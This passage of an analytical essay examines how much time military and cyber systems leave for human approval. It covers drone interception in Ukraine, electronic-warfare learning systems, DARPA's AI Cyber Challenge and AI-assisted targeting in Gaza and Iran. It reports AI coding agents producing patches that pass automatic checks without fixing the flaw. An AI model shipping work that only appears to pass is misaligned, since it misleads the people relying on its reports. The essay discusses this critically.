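Ukraine's interception figures show how hard the job has become. OBOZ.UA's *Россия сконцентрировала террор на столице Украины и ускоренно модернизирует баллистику* (2026) gives these totals for long-range attack drones and decoys:

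| Month in 2026 | Launched | Intercepted | Not intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 8,150 | 7,642 | 508 |
| June | 5,749 | 5,289 | 460 |
| July | 4,515 | 4,073 | 442 |
| August | 5,004 | 4,307 | 697 |
| September | 6,438 | 5,575 | 863 |

Russia launched about a fifth fewer drones in September than in May, but the number that avoided interception was 70% higher. OBOZ.UA, a Ukrainian outlet, mainly blames jet drones, together with Russia's constant changes of tactics and design. It also notes that official figures for jet drones are hard to reconcile. President Volodymyr Zelensky said on 26 September that Russia had used more than 2,730 jet drones that month and that Ukraine had stopped over 1,500, or about 55%. Air Force reports up to the same date implied fewer than 700 strikes.

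All these numbers come from the defending side. They combine interceptor drones with missiles, fighter aircraft and jamming, so they don't give a hit rate for interceptor drones alone. They also don't show how many attack drones escaped because approval came too late.

Yurii Ihnat, the Air Force's spokesman, has described a different shortage, saying that ground-based air defence works "if there are missiles" and that he wants manufacturers to deliver new defences that can be produced quickly at scale (UNN's *Russia sharply increased attacks using jet-powered drones in September* (2026)). Removing human approval would not increase the supply of missiles.

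### Jamming, casualties and manpower

Fibre-optic drones help show whether speed is removing the operator from attacks. Russia was the first to use them at scale. They trail a thin control cable that jammers cannot block, but the cable gives the pilot no extra time. Its wide use therefore suggests that the main obstacle is keeping the link to the drone, rather than the pilot's speed.

The targets also usually leave time for human approval. A warehouse or a propane tank doesn't move, so an officer could take several minutes to approve a strike on it. A moving vehicle leaves less time, but a pilot who has found it on camera can usually mark it in seconds. Experts interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* also name electronic warfare as one of the main drivers of autonomy. They mention cases in which an operator cannot react within fractions of a second, so speed plays some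 part. One of them expects operators to remain necessary in the short and medium term, partly because a drone that makes an error on a long flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians.

Operators also need protection because they have become prime targets, as Kramer notes, and a radio link can reveal where they are. The Cipher Brief essay reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a week to Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit. Fedorov has said that Ukraine "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield". The near-term aim is to let operators fly drones from anywhere in the country, and the ultimate aim is full autonomy.

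The near-term aim would save pilots' lives while still requiring their approval. In late 2025, Ukrainian ground robots held front-line positions for 45 days while soldiers controlled them from safe locations. But when jamming makes a distant pilot ineffective, an army has to move the pilot closer, find a link the enemy can't jam, or let the drone finish the mission on its own.

Better communications may do less to solve the shortage of soldiers. Fedorov said on taking office that 200,000 troops were absent without leave and that two million men were avoiding mobilisation. According to the Cipher Brief essay, front-line units are at 50–60% of full strength, and some are at only 30%. UNIAN reports that Ukraine sees autonomy as a way to reduce the number of decisions each operator makes and perhaps let one person control many drones. Even with a perfect link, that person might be unable to check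 each target.

Defenders have only as much time to decide as the attack allows. The Cipher Brief essay argues that requiring human approval for every interception during a saturation attack could lead to more deaths than letting a supervised machine fire under rules set in advance. This is plausible when dozens of drones approach a city at once, particularly because a Shahed, like an anti-ship missile, has no crew.

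Ukrainian fighters also use this airspace. They flew about 1,300 air-cover sorties in August, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrainian Forces down some 4,700 aerial targets, over 48,000 drones in Sept* (2026). Small interceptor drones may pose little danger to a fast jet, but longer-range weapons firing automatically could shoot down friendly aircraft, as Patriot batteries did in 2003. Closing an area to friendly aircraft during a raid would reduce that risk but remove some of Ukraine's best defences against the jet drones.

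### The American response in 2026

In late September, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to field counter-drone weapons faster. In a corrected version of his memorandum, dated 5 November, he tells officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The corrections mostly concern which lawyers handle the reviews.

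The approvals that Hegseth wants to accelerate come long before anyone fires. A Pentagon release published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer lists four: permission to operate a system, permission to use radio frequencies, weapons safety reviews and legal reviews. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. If an approval authority does not act within 30 days, the requester is to notify Hegseth's office.

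The memorandum explicitly keeps the existing rules on operational use, so it doesn't change what human approval is needed before a shot. It might get equipment to a base like Langley sooner, but it doesn't give the base new authority to shoot down drones.

Faster reviews could still affect human control indirectly. The armed services will not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Software that lets a weapon fire without confirmation ought to count as such a change, but someone has to recognise it as one. Small Wars Journal warns that the Pentagon built its procedures around hardware, while a software update a week after delivery can greatly expand what a weapon does.

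On 30 September, Hegseth also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer to build autonomous and robotic systems and supply them across the armed forces. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* quotes him as saying, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." He was referring to how fast the military can adopt new weapons, and the announcement set no new rule on who approves their use. The command could still make autonomous weapons much more common.

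A revision of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, could change the role of human approval more directly. A presidential memorandum of 5 June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive.

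## Electronic warfare and network defence

Electronic warfare is the contest to use radio, radar and infrared signals and to deny them to an enemy. It includes the jamming that cuts drones off from their pilots in Ukraine. Machines have made many of the individual moves for decades, without the public argument that surrounds armed drones. Software that defends computer networks also sometimes acts without human approval. Both kinds of system can act faster than any person, but they cannot always detect whether their actions worked.

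### Flares without the pilot's approval

A radar warning receiver on a military aircraft measures features of an incoming signal, such as its frequency and the timing of its pulses, and compares them with a stored library of known radars. The aircraft's computer uses a match to choose a countermeasure, such as jamming the radar or releasing chaff to confuse it. Other sensors detect heat-seeking missiles, and the aircraft releases flares against them.

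The ALE-47, an American dispenser of chaff and flares, lets the crew choose how much control to keep. According to *ALE 47*, a description of the system, in fully automatic mode the computer analyses the threat, chooses what to release and in what pattern, and releases it without the crew's consent. In semi-automatic mode it makes the same choices but needs the crew's consent to release. In manual mode the crew decides whether to respond and picks a preprogrammed response.

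These labels vary between aircraft. A US Army manual for the Chinook helicopter, *TM 1-1520-240-10*, describes a semi-automatic mode in which the ALE-47 releases flares as soon as the missile detector reports a threat, "without operator action".

Speed is a good reason to release flares automatically. A shoulder-launched missile fired from 2.5 km away at an average speed of 500 m per second arrives in 5 seconds. If the detector needs 1 second and the flares have to leave the aircraft 2 seconds before impact, the pilot has 2 seconds to notice a warning, believe it and press a button. A mistaken release usually wastes a few flares, whereas a late one can lose the aircraft and everyone aboard. People still decide beforehand what the machine will do, by writing the mission data file that links each threat to a response.

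### Radars that aren't in the library

This arrangement works only if the library contains the signal. Existing airborne systems are good at identifying analog radars on fixed frequencies, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA issues solicitation for EW program to counter digitally programmable adaptive radar* (2012). A modern radar generates its signal in software, so its operators can change the waveform without changing the hardware. The library may therefore contain the signal they transmit in peacetime but not the one they have reserved for war.

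The U.S. Army's *Army fast-tracks adaptable radars for congested environments* describes a radar that uses machine learning to find clear parts of the spectrum and adjust its waveform to fit them. The researchers wanted to avoid interference from commercial networks, but a radar that keeps changing its signal is also harder to recognise.

Two American jamming aircraft, the Prowler and the Growler, carried electronic warfare officers who could analyse an unfamiliar signal in flight and work out a way to jam it, according to The National Interest. The result depended on the officer's skill, and most combat aircraft have no such officer.

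Cognitive electronic warfare is an attempt to automate that officer's work, with a learning system that chooses and adjusts countermeasures as signals change. Haigh (2026), in *Cognitive RF Systems*, a lecture by an engineer who co-wrote a textbook on the subject, describes a loop that runs roughly as follows:

1. Receivers detect the signals around the aircraft.
2. Software classifies each source and flags any that it doesn't recognise.
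3. The system chooses a technique and predicts its effect.
4. It applies the technique and compares the predicted effect with what the receivers pick up.
5. It updates its expectations and chooses again.

A single transceiver can have more than 1,000 adjustable settings, and Haigh says the decisions are made in milliseconds or less. Shephard Media's *Fast decisions from cognitive electronic warfare technology may be crucial* reports her warning that an unfamiliar emitter can be lethal in under a minute. Suppose a system needs 20 attempts to find a technique that works, and each takes a tenth of a second. Without human approval, the search takes 2 seconds. It takes 62 seconds if an officer spends 3 seconds approving each attempt, but 5 seconds if the officer approves the whole search once, within set limits.

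The system also has to learn from very little data, because a crew facing a rare radar mode may be killed before encountering it several times. Haigh's solution is to train a large neural network before the mission, freeze most of it, and retrain only a small final part in flight.

### A reward that the jammer can't see

Researchers usually treat the choice of technique as a learning problem in which each action earns a reward. Amuru, Tekin and colleagues (2014), in *Jamming Bandits*, applied this idea to a jammer attacking a radio link. They modelled it as a multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler who has to discover which of several slot machines pays best. Each "arm" is a combination of signal type, power and pulse length. In simplified form, the jammer tries to maximise

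*(share of messages spoiled − target share) ÷ power used*

with a reward of zero if it misses the target. They measured its progress by regret, the total reward it has lost by not using the best technique from the start. They proved that regret grows more slowly than the number of attempts, so the average loss shrinks. If regret grew with the square root of the number of attempts, for instance, the average loss after 10,000 attempts would be a tenth of what it was after 100.

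*Linear Jamming Bandits* (2022) argues that good long-run performance may come too late for an aircraft under threat. Its method tries to learn from fewer attempts by exploiting similarities between jamming techniques. *Co-Evolving Zero-Day Jamming* (2026) rewards stealth as well as effectiveness, because a victim that detects the jamming moves to another channel and the jammer has to find it again.

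The more basic difficulty is measuring the reward. Amuru and colleagues' jammer picks up the short messages a receiver sends to confirm or deny that data arrived. An enemy radar sends its target no such report, so the jammer has to infer its success from outside. The patent *Realtime electronic countermeasure assessment* (2024) proposes looking for a change in the radar's signal or for a missile that goes astray, which is convincing evidence but comes late.

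The radar has an easier task because it can measure how well it receives its own echoes. In *A Unified Anti-Jamming Design in Complex Environments Based on Cross-Modal Fusion* (2025), a learning radar scores 30 when there is no interference and can score as low as −100 when jamming succeeds. When interference is partial, its score is its measured signal quality.

An illustrative calculation shows how little a jammer may learn from the radar's reaction. Suppose that a technique works 30% of the time. The radar's tracking signal stops in 90% of successes, but also in 40% of failures, because the enemy has handed the tracking to another radar. If the signal stops, the chance that the technique worked is

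*(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 49%*

If the enemy deliberately switches the signal off in 90% of failures, the figure falls to 30%, the same as before the jammer acted. The system would then be learning from uninformative evidence. Research on both sides is public. *Deep multi-intentional inverse reinforcement learning for cognitive multi-function radar inverse cognition* (2024) describes a way to infer a radar's goals from its intercepted signals, while *Meta-Cognition. An Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Cognitive Radars* (2022) belongs to work on radars that hide their strategy.

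### From DARPA's programmes to equipment in service

DARPA began its Adaptive Radar Countermeasures programme in 2012. It says the goal was to let aircraft generate effective countermeasures against new and adaptive radars "in real-time in the field". A related programme from about 2010, Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare, tried to do the same against radio communications. It aimed in part to judge a jammer's effect only from changes in the enemy's transmissions.

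The contractor BAE Systems won the second phase of the radar programme in 2014, according to its *New Intelligent EW System to Counter Evolving Radar Threats* (2014), and the third in 2016, which brought the value of its contract to $35.5 million. Mönch's *DARPA’s Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) project* reports that BAE said it had "successfully demonstrated" in the second phase that its system could characterise and counter advanced threats in a closed-loop test. This is the maker's own claim, and it concerns a test environment, where engineers can look at the radar's side to see whether the jamming worked, which a crew over enemy territory can't do.

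Claims about equipment in service need similar care. Lockheed Martin's Joe Ottaviano said in Military Embedded Systems' *Cognitive electronic warfare* that Block 2 of a US Navy programme to upgrade ships' electronic warfare equipment "is designed to deal with adaptive radars". This is a design aim, and a system can detect an adaptive radar without learning during a mission. Britain planned to bring an electronic warfare drone, StormShroud, into service in 2026, according to the UK Government's *UK drone transformation to strengthen Armed Forces*. The drone flies without a crew but could still use a fixed library, and the announcement doesn't mention learning or specify who approves the drone's jamming.

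The use of cognitive techniques is better documented in headquarters. According to Armada International, Haigh and her co-author Andrusenko expected armed forces to adopt them piecemeal, and pointed to the US Army's Electronic Warfare Planning and Management Tool, which already used some. That tool helps people make decisions, while the flare dispensers that act on their own follow fixed rules. Autonomous execution in electronic warfare therefore began without AI that learns, and such AI has so far had a more visible effect on planning than on automatic responses.

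### What people still control

People mostly set limits on jamming in advance. American forces keep a Joint Restricted Frequency List of frequencies that friendly jammers must avoid at particular times and places. *The Joint Restricted Frequency List* divides these frequencies into three groups. Taboo frequencies, such as those for distress calls, are too important to jam at all. Guarded frequencies carry enemy signals that intelligence staff want to hear, and protected ones carry friendly traffic.

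A learning jammer makes such limits more important. The reward in *Jamming Bandits* counts the enemy's lost messages and the power used, but has no penalty for disrupting friendly messages. A system with only that reward could choose a technique that also silenced its own side's radios. Engineers can prevent this by blocking the listed frequencies in software, so that the system never tries them. But the block covers only what is on the list, which goes out of date as units move. Haigh said in JED's *FTCN Replay* (2026) that permission to share fresh information is harder to get than the technology, and that American forces have largely failed to adopt a NATO standard for exchanging observations of the spectrum.

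In electronic warfare, speed isn't always a reason to skip human approval. In spring 2024 the airline Finnair suspended flights to Tartu in Estonia for a month because GPS interference had made landings there unreliable. Such interference lasts for hours or days, so an officer has time to decide whether to start it. Armed forces can require a person to approve the start, area and frequencies of the interference, and still let a machine choose techniques within those limits.

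Permission to transmit matters most before a war. US joint doctrine, quoted in Army Times' *Pentagon updates electronic warfare handbook with new cross-branch approach*, describes spectrum operations that mainly coordinate access in peacetime and shift to attack as a crisis approaches armed conflict. Jamming an early-warning radar during a crisis could look like the start of an air raid. Two automatic systems reacting to each other's signals could escalate to such jamming before an officer on either side knew.

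Deception is harder to control by permission, because the opponent supplies the data the system learns from. Haigh recommends varied training data and cites a 2017 experiment in which researchers fooled a recognition model by putting stickers on stop signs. She also argues that testers should assess how a system learns, since the model they approve will change after deployment. This would be hard, because they would have to show that the system learns safely from signals nobody has seen.

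### A contest for software that repairs software

Automated computer defences already quarantine suspicious files and block connections. Repairing the underlying software flaw takes more judgement, because changing a program can break something else.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested whether machines could find software flaws without human help. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched real open-source software for flaws, most of which the organisers had inserted. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems ran for about 143 hours on 53 projects, and that each system had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The rules prohibited human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), which came second.

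Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and a successful task cost about $152. The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted, 18 by DARPA's initial count and 25 in Zhang and colleagues' later analysis.

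These totals combine seven systems, some of which failed for reasons unrelated to finding flaws. The second- and third-placed systems stopped working partway through, while Team Atlanta's kept running and won with 392.8 points to the runner-up's 219.4. Patch accuracy varied even more, from about 84% correct for the winner to 32% for the third-placed team and 23% for the fourth.

Zhang and colleagues also ran two simpler AI agents on the planted flaws and had two people review the results. One agent, Claude Code, produced patches that passed every automatic check for some of the flaws, but for 38% of those flaws, none of its patches was correct. The figure for the other agent was 46%. Some patches stopped the crash but left the flaw in place, and one made an image library produce the wrong colours. The agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, so newer ones would probably do better.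 But the test shows why automatic checks alone are a poor substitute for approval, since a patch can pass them without fixing the flaw, just as a radar can go silent without the jamming having worked.

Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories* quotes Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig as saying, "Offense has the cheapest verifier." An attacker learns at once whether a break-in worked, while a defender has to check that a patch closes the hole and breaks nothing else.

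The contest had no attackers trying to defeat the patches, and nobody depended on the altered software. DARPA then paid the finalists to look for flaws in important real software and tracked how they worked with its maintainers. The finalists had found 83 flaws by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### How little time the Zero Day Clock leaves

Epp created the Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks the time between public disclosure of a software flaw and its first known use in an attack. It draws on 3,515 exploited flaws. The median time fell from 771 days in 2018 to 84 days in 2021, 6 days in 2023 and 4 hours in 2024, according to Resilient Cyber. The mean fell below a month in 2025, then below a week and below a day in 2026, The Cipher Brief reports. Its makers project an hour later in 2026 and a minute by 2028.

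The trend's direction is fairly clear, but its size is uncertain. The Clock's data suggest that attackers exploited most of the flaws counted for 2025 before disclosure. But the security company VulnCheck found that nearly 30% were exploited on or before the day they were officially listed, up from 24%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*. The number of previously unknown flaws used in attacks has barely changed, from 84 in 2021 to 90 in 2025, according to SafeBreach's *AI & The Vulnerability Lifecycle* (2026). Much of the fall in the median came before 2023, when AI could do little to help attackers write exploits.

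Even the shorter intervals leave time for some human decisions. Suppose a machine takes the contest's average of 45 minutes to write a patch:

| Time from disclosure to attack | Left for a person to review the patch |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 23 hours 15 minutes |
| 4 hours | 3 hours 15 minutes |
| 1 hour | 15 minutes |
| 1 minute | none, and the patch is 44 minutes late |

Zhang and colleagues' reviewers needed two person-weeks for 110 results, or about 44 minutes for each. A careful review fits into four hours but not into one minute. With only one minute, removing the reviewer wouldn't help, because the patch itself would take too long. The defender would need a cruder measure that software can apply immediately, such as blocking access to the program. The defender would also need such a measure when an attack comes before disclosure.

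There may be time for one review but not for a thousand. However, fewer than 2% of known flaws are ever exploited, according to *Great Patching Lessons To Learn From The Zero Day Clock* (Grimes, 2026), so an organisation that could predict which ones would be exploited would need far fewer reviewers. An organisation that can't predict this is limited by a shortage of staff as much as by a lack of time.

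### Actions that someone can undo

The Cipher Brief essay argues that rules on human approval should distinguish between reversible and irreversible actions, and between contained and uncontained effects. This is a sensible basis for allowing more autonomy in network defence, but reversing an action doesn't undo everything that happened in the meantime.

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike automatically sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update within 90 minutes. Staff still had to repair many machines by hand, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

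A better test includes the cost of an error until someone corrects it. If *p* is the chance that an alarm is genuine, acting without approval is worthwhile when

*p × damage prevented by not waiting > (1 − p) × cost per hour × hours until someone undoes it*

Suppose that software can cut a computer off from the network, and that a mistake takes two hours to undo. If interrupting an employee's laptop costs $50 an hour and acting at once prevents $5,000 of damage, the software should act when the alarm is at least 2% likely to be genuine. If interrupting a payment system costs $100,000 an hour and acting at once prevents $50,000 of damage, the alarm has to be at least 80% likely to be genuine. The action is equally reversible in both cases, but only the laptop is an easy case for acting without approval. Money is the wrong measure when an interruption could endanger a hospital patient.

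Defenders can limit the damage from errors by trying a patch on a few machines first, keeping the old version ready and letting a block expire unless a person renews it. These measures work inside their own network. If software struck back at an attacker's computer, it might disable someone else's machine that the attacker had hijacked, and the defender would have no way to restore it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes cyber weapons, so its rules on human judgement don't cover such a strike.

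## AI-assisted target lists in Gaza and Iran

A defender has to respond to an incoming missile before it hits. An attacker planning a strike chooses when to begin and how many targets to hit, and can usually spend another ten minutes on a target without losing a ship or a base. Israel and the United States both say that a person approves each such strike, but software has greatly increased the number of targets sent to that person. Their campaigns in Gaza and Iran are therefore a test of whether approval has to be fast or the military only prefers it to be.

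### From sensor data to a strike

Armed forces arrange the steps of a planned strike differently, but the work is roughly as follows:

| Step | What people have traditionally done | What software can now do |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Gather images, intercepted calls and reports | Merge the data and mark possible targets |
| Identification | Decide what a building is or who a person is | Score or classify the candidate |
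| Nomination | Check that the target serves the campaign's aims and rank it | Produce a ranked list |
| Choice of weapon | Match the target with an aircraft or missile | Suggest a unit and weapon |
| Legal and collateral checks | Judge whether the target is lawful and estimate civilian deaths | Estimate damage and the number of people nearby |
| Approval | A commander authorises the strike | Nothing, according to both armed forces |
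| Strike | A crew launches the weapon | Draft and send the orders, and guide the weapon |

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University, describe software that does much of the work in the third column. Speeding up the early steps doesn't by itself shorten the approval. The time available for each one is

*reviewers × hours each one works ÷ number of targets*

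If software produces ten times as many targets and the army doesn't add reviewers or days, each target gets a tenth of the review time. In a planned campaign, commanders control the number of targets, reviewers and days, whereas a ship's captain can't choose how many missiles arrive.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site Local Call published an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham into Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. The investigation relied on six anonymous intelligence officers who had served in the war.

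In their account, Lavender gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed group, as Fortune (2024) also reported. The software learned from data on known members and looked for people with similar traits, such as often changing phones. Commanders then chose the score above which someone counted as a suspect, which partly determined the length of the list. At its longest, the list had about 37,000 names, according to the investigation archived by the AI Incident Database.

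The sources said that during the first weeks of the war, officers could adopt Lavender's lists without checking why it had picked someone or looking at the underlying intelligence. One source, identified as B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure the target was a man. In a passage quoted by Common Dreams, he told Abraham that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Each strike still had to pass a separate check on civilian deaths.

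The difference between a quick check and a longer one is large:

| | 20 seconds per target | 10 minutes per target |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals by one reviewer in an hour | 180 | 6 |
| Reviewer time for 1,000 targets | 5.6 hours | 167 hours |
| Reviewer time for 37,000 targets | 206 hours | 6,167 hours |

B. said he handled "dozens" of targets a day. If that meant 48, he spent 16 minutes a day on them, or 20 seconds each. If the army had given him no other work, he could have spent ten minutes on each target in an eight-hour shift. At that rate, 100 people would have needed about eight working days to review the whole list.

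The quick check confirmed only that a target was male, so it could not catch a man whom Lavender had wrongly marked. If a militant had given his phone to a son, for example, B. would still have heard a male voice. The sources said the army had examined a sample of Lavender's choices by hand and found about 10% of them wrong. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked, but nobody has shown that it did, or how many of those people the army attacked.

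The collateral check reportedly had weaknesses too. According to the investigation, software estimated how many people were in a house from its normal number of residents and the share of the neighbourhood that had left. If half the neighbourhood had left, the software counted a house of ten as holding five, even if all ten had stayed. The sources also said that in the early weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant.

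The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects much of this. It told The Guardian, which had advance access to the investigation, that the supposed system was "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that commanders weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike individually.

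The two accounts of how analysts review targets can both be true, because the military described what analysts are supposed to do and the sources described what they did. But the accounts conflict on what the software is for. The Guardian later reported a 2023 talk in which an Israeli intelligence colonel described a machine-learning tool that finds unknown members of armed groups based on known ones. The talk makes the military's flat denial hard to accept, but doesn't confirm the sources' figure of 20 seconds. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that Israel used these tools more for speed than for accuracy. It also cautions that outsiders can't fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

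### Maven and the campaign against Iran

The main American system is Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It combines more than 150 kinds of data on a shared display, where staff can develop targets and send orders. Every regional US command uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

Maven's best-known result is a saving in staff. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used it in 2022 to do targeting work with 20 people that had required 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. If the two teams did equal work, staff time per target fell by 99%, so a target that once took ten hours of staff time would take six minutes. Some of this saving is harmless, such as no longer retyping coordinates from one computer into another. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the time saved had been spent on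 checking.

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about Maven, says the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. The models include Anthropic's Claude. She told GZERO Media (2026) that the process now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check its results. Her figures describe how many targets the software can process, not how many were approved or struck.

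The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and had passed 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). After the first day, they therefore averaged roughly a quarter as many targets a day. If Manson's figure is right, Maven could have processed far more targets, so it didn't determine the pace.

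Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry into one of the first day's strikes attributed the pace to the Trump administration's order for an overwhelming air assault. The order left less time to finalise targets, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Maven made the order easier to carry out by cutting much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes.

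Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, wrote in March that humans would always decide what to shoot and when. ABC 17 News reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later told senators, "AI is not making lethal decisions." No public evidence contradicts them about who makes the final decision. In these statements, neither man said how long a review took or what information the approver had.

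### The school in Minab

On that first day, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that American missiles had hit the school.

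The best-supported cause is outdated information. The school stood on land that had been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main US targeting database still listed it as a military site. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated the school from the base and it had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database.

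The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting staff used an image about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, which would have shown the pitch by then. The staff may have had an older picture, or one that showed the building but nothing that identified it as a school.

The evidence on AI is thinner, because Bloomberg's account comes from unnamed officials describing a report that the Pentagon has not released. They said staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and it then appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. They also said some people at Central Command relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or contradictory intelligence. If they are right, this was automation bias, and the users may also have trusted the software to do a check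 it was not designed to do.

Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it. This reporting doesn't support claims that an AI "chose" the school. People had classified it as a military site years earlier, and nothing in the reporting shows that Claude helped select the target, although Maven included the model.

Staff cuts probably mattered too. Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site. At ten minutes per target, ten people could have reviewed 1,000 targets in just over two working days, while one person would have needed about 21. Officials were unsure whether a review would have flagged the site, but reviews normally include mapping the civilians around a target, and this school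 operated openly.

The building had been a school for years, so planners had no reason to hurry their review of it. Even after launch, a Tomahawk flying at roughly 880 km/h takes almost an hour to travel 800 km.

Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. They concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that the failure "went beyond negligence". Their finding isn't a court judgment. The duty to verify a target applies whether a person or a program proposed it.

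In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that they intended to hold the full American report on the Iran school strike until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The investigation is officially still open.

Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function has already caught some. Central Command has also tightened its procedures, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Automated checks are a sensible use of the time software saves, and checking the target list against a public map might have caught this error. But automated checks could also encourage the trust that caused the trouble, because staff would have some reason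 to expect a warning.

### Doctrine that expects AI to act first

Pentagon officials approved revised instructions for choosing targets in April 2026 but did not announce them. Bloomberg revealed the change in June, in a report that NDTV republished as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The document is not classified, but officials have not published it.

A new chapter on the future predicts a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In effect, humans would have a limited time to veto an action instead of having to approve it first. The document says that fast warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying on AI output without human oversight, and says that automation can't replace human thinking.

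This is a forecast and does not authorise anyone to strike without approval. The wording is also vague, since an AI that "initiates actions" might send a drone to take another picture or launch a missile. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

Still, the doctrine uses the speed of war to justify autonomy in all targeting, including strikes that staff plan days ahead. The normal American cycle for planning air sorties takes 72 hours, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. A ten-minute review is 0.2% of that, and with enough reviewers, many reviews can run at the same time. For such strikes, speeding up data collection and aircraft coordination would save far more time than removing the approver.

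Britain is building a similar network but has not announced the same change in the human role. In 2025 its government promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web", due by 2027, that would connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed forces. A ship or satellite might find a threat, and an F-35, a drone or a cyber operation could then disable it. British policy requires "appropriate human oversight", which the ministry describes as involvement that suits the context, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. This allows a long review of a building and a short one of a moving vehicle, but sets no minimum for either.

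### Targets that move

Officers reasonably object that longer reviews can let fleeting targets escape. A mobile missile launcher can fire at a city, drive away and hide before a slow headquarters finishes its review, and if the launcher survives, it may kill more people when it fires again. In 1991, coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's Scud launchers for weeks, but a survey for the US Air Force later found no indisputable proof that they had destroyed any.

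Suppose a launcher leaves ten minutes after firing, finding and identifying it takes one minute, and a nearby aircraft needs five minutes to hit it. An officer then has four minutes to decide, which is too short for a ten-minute review but 12 times as long as B.'s. If the nearest weapon is an hour away, even instant approval would come too late, and the force would do better to keep a drone watching the launcher.

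According to Abraham's sources, the Israeli military used a separate system, called "Where's Daddy?", to alert officers when a suspect entered his family's house. But the sources said hours sometimes passed between the alert and the bombing, and that in some cases the man had left and the strike killed only his family. The military might argue that a militant at home tonight could be gone tomorrow, but officers could have used ten minutes of those hours to confirm who he was and whether he was still there. That would have made the strike more accurate, even by purely military standards.

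The need for surprise is a better argument for speed in Iran. American planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, so hitting many targets at once had military value. The missiles had to arrive close together, but the approvals could have come days earlier. A longer review might have delayed the opening attack, which carried some risk of a leak or of Iran moving its forces. The officials who described the inquiry did not say that any such risk prevented another review of the school.

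Commanders could reserve short reviews for targets that are about to move or fire, and require longer ones for buildings. Someone other than the officer under time pressure would then have to decide which targets qualify for a short review.

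## Language-model staff agents

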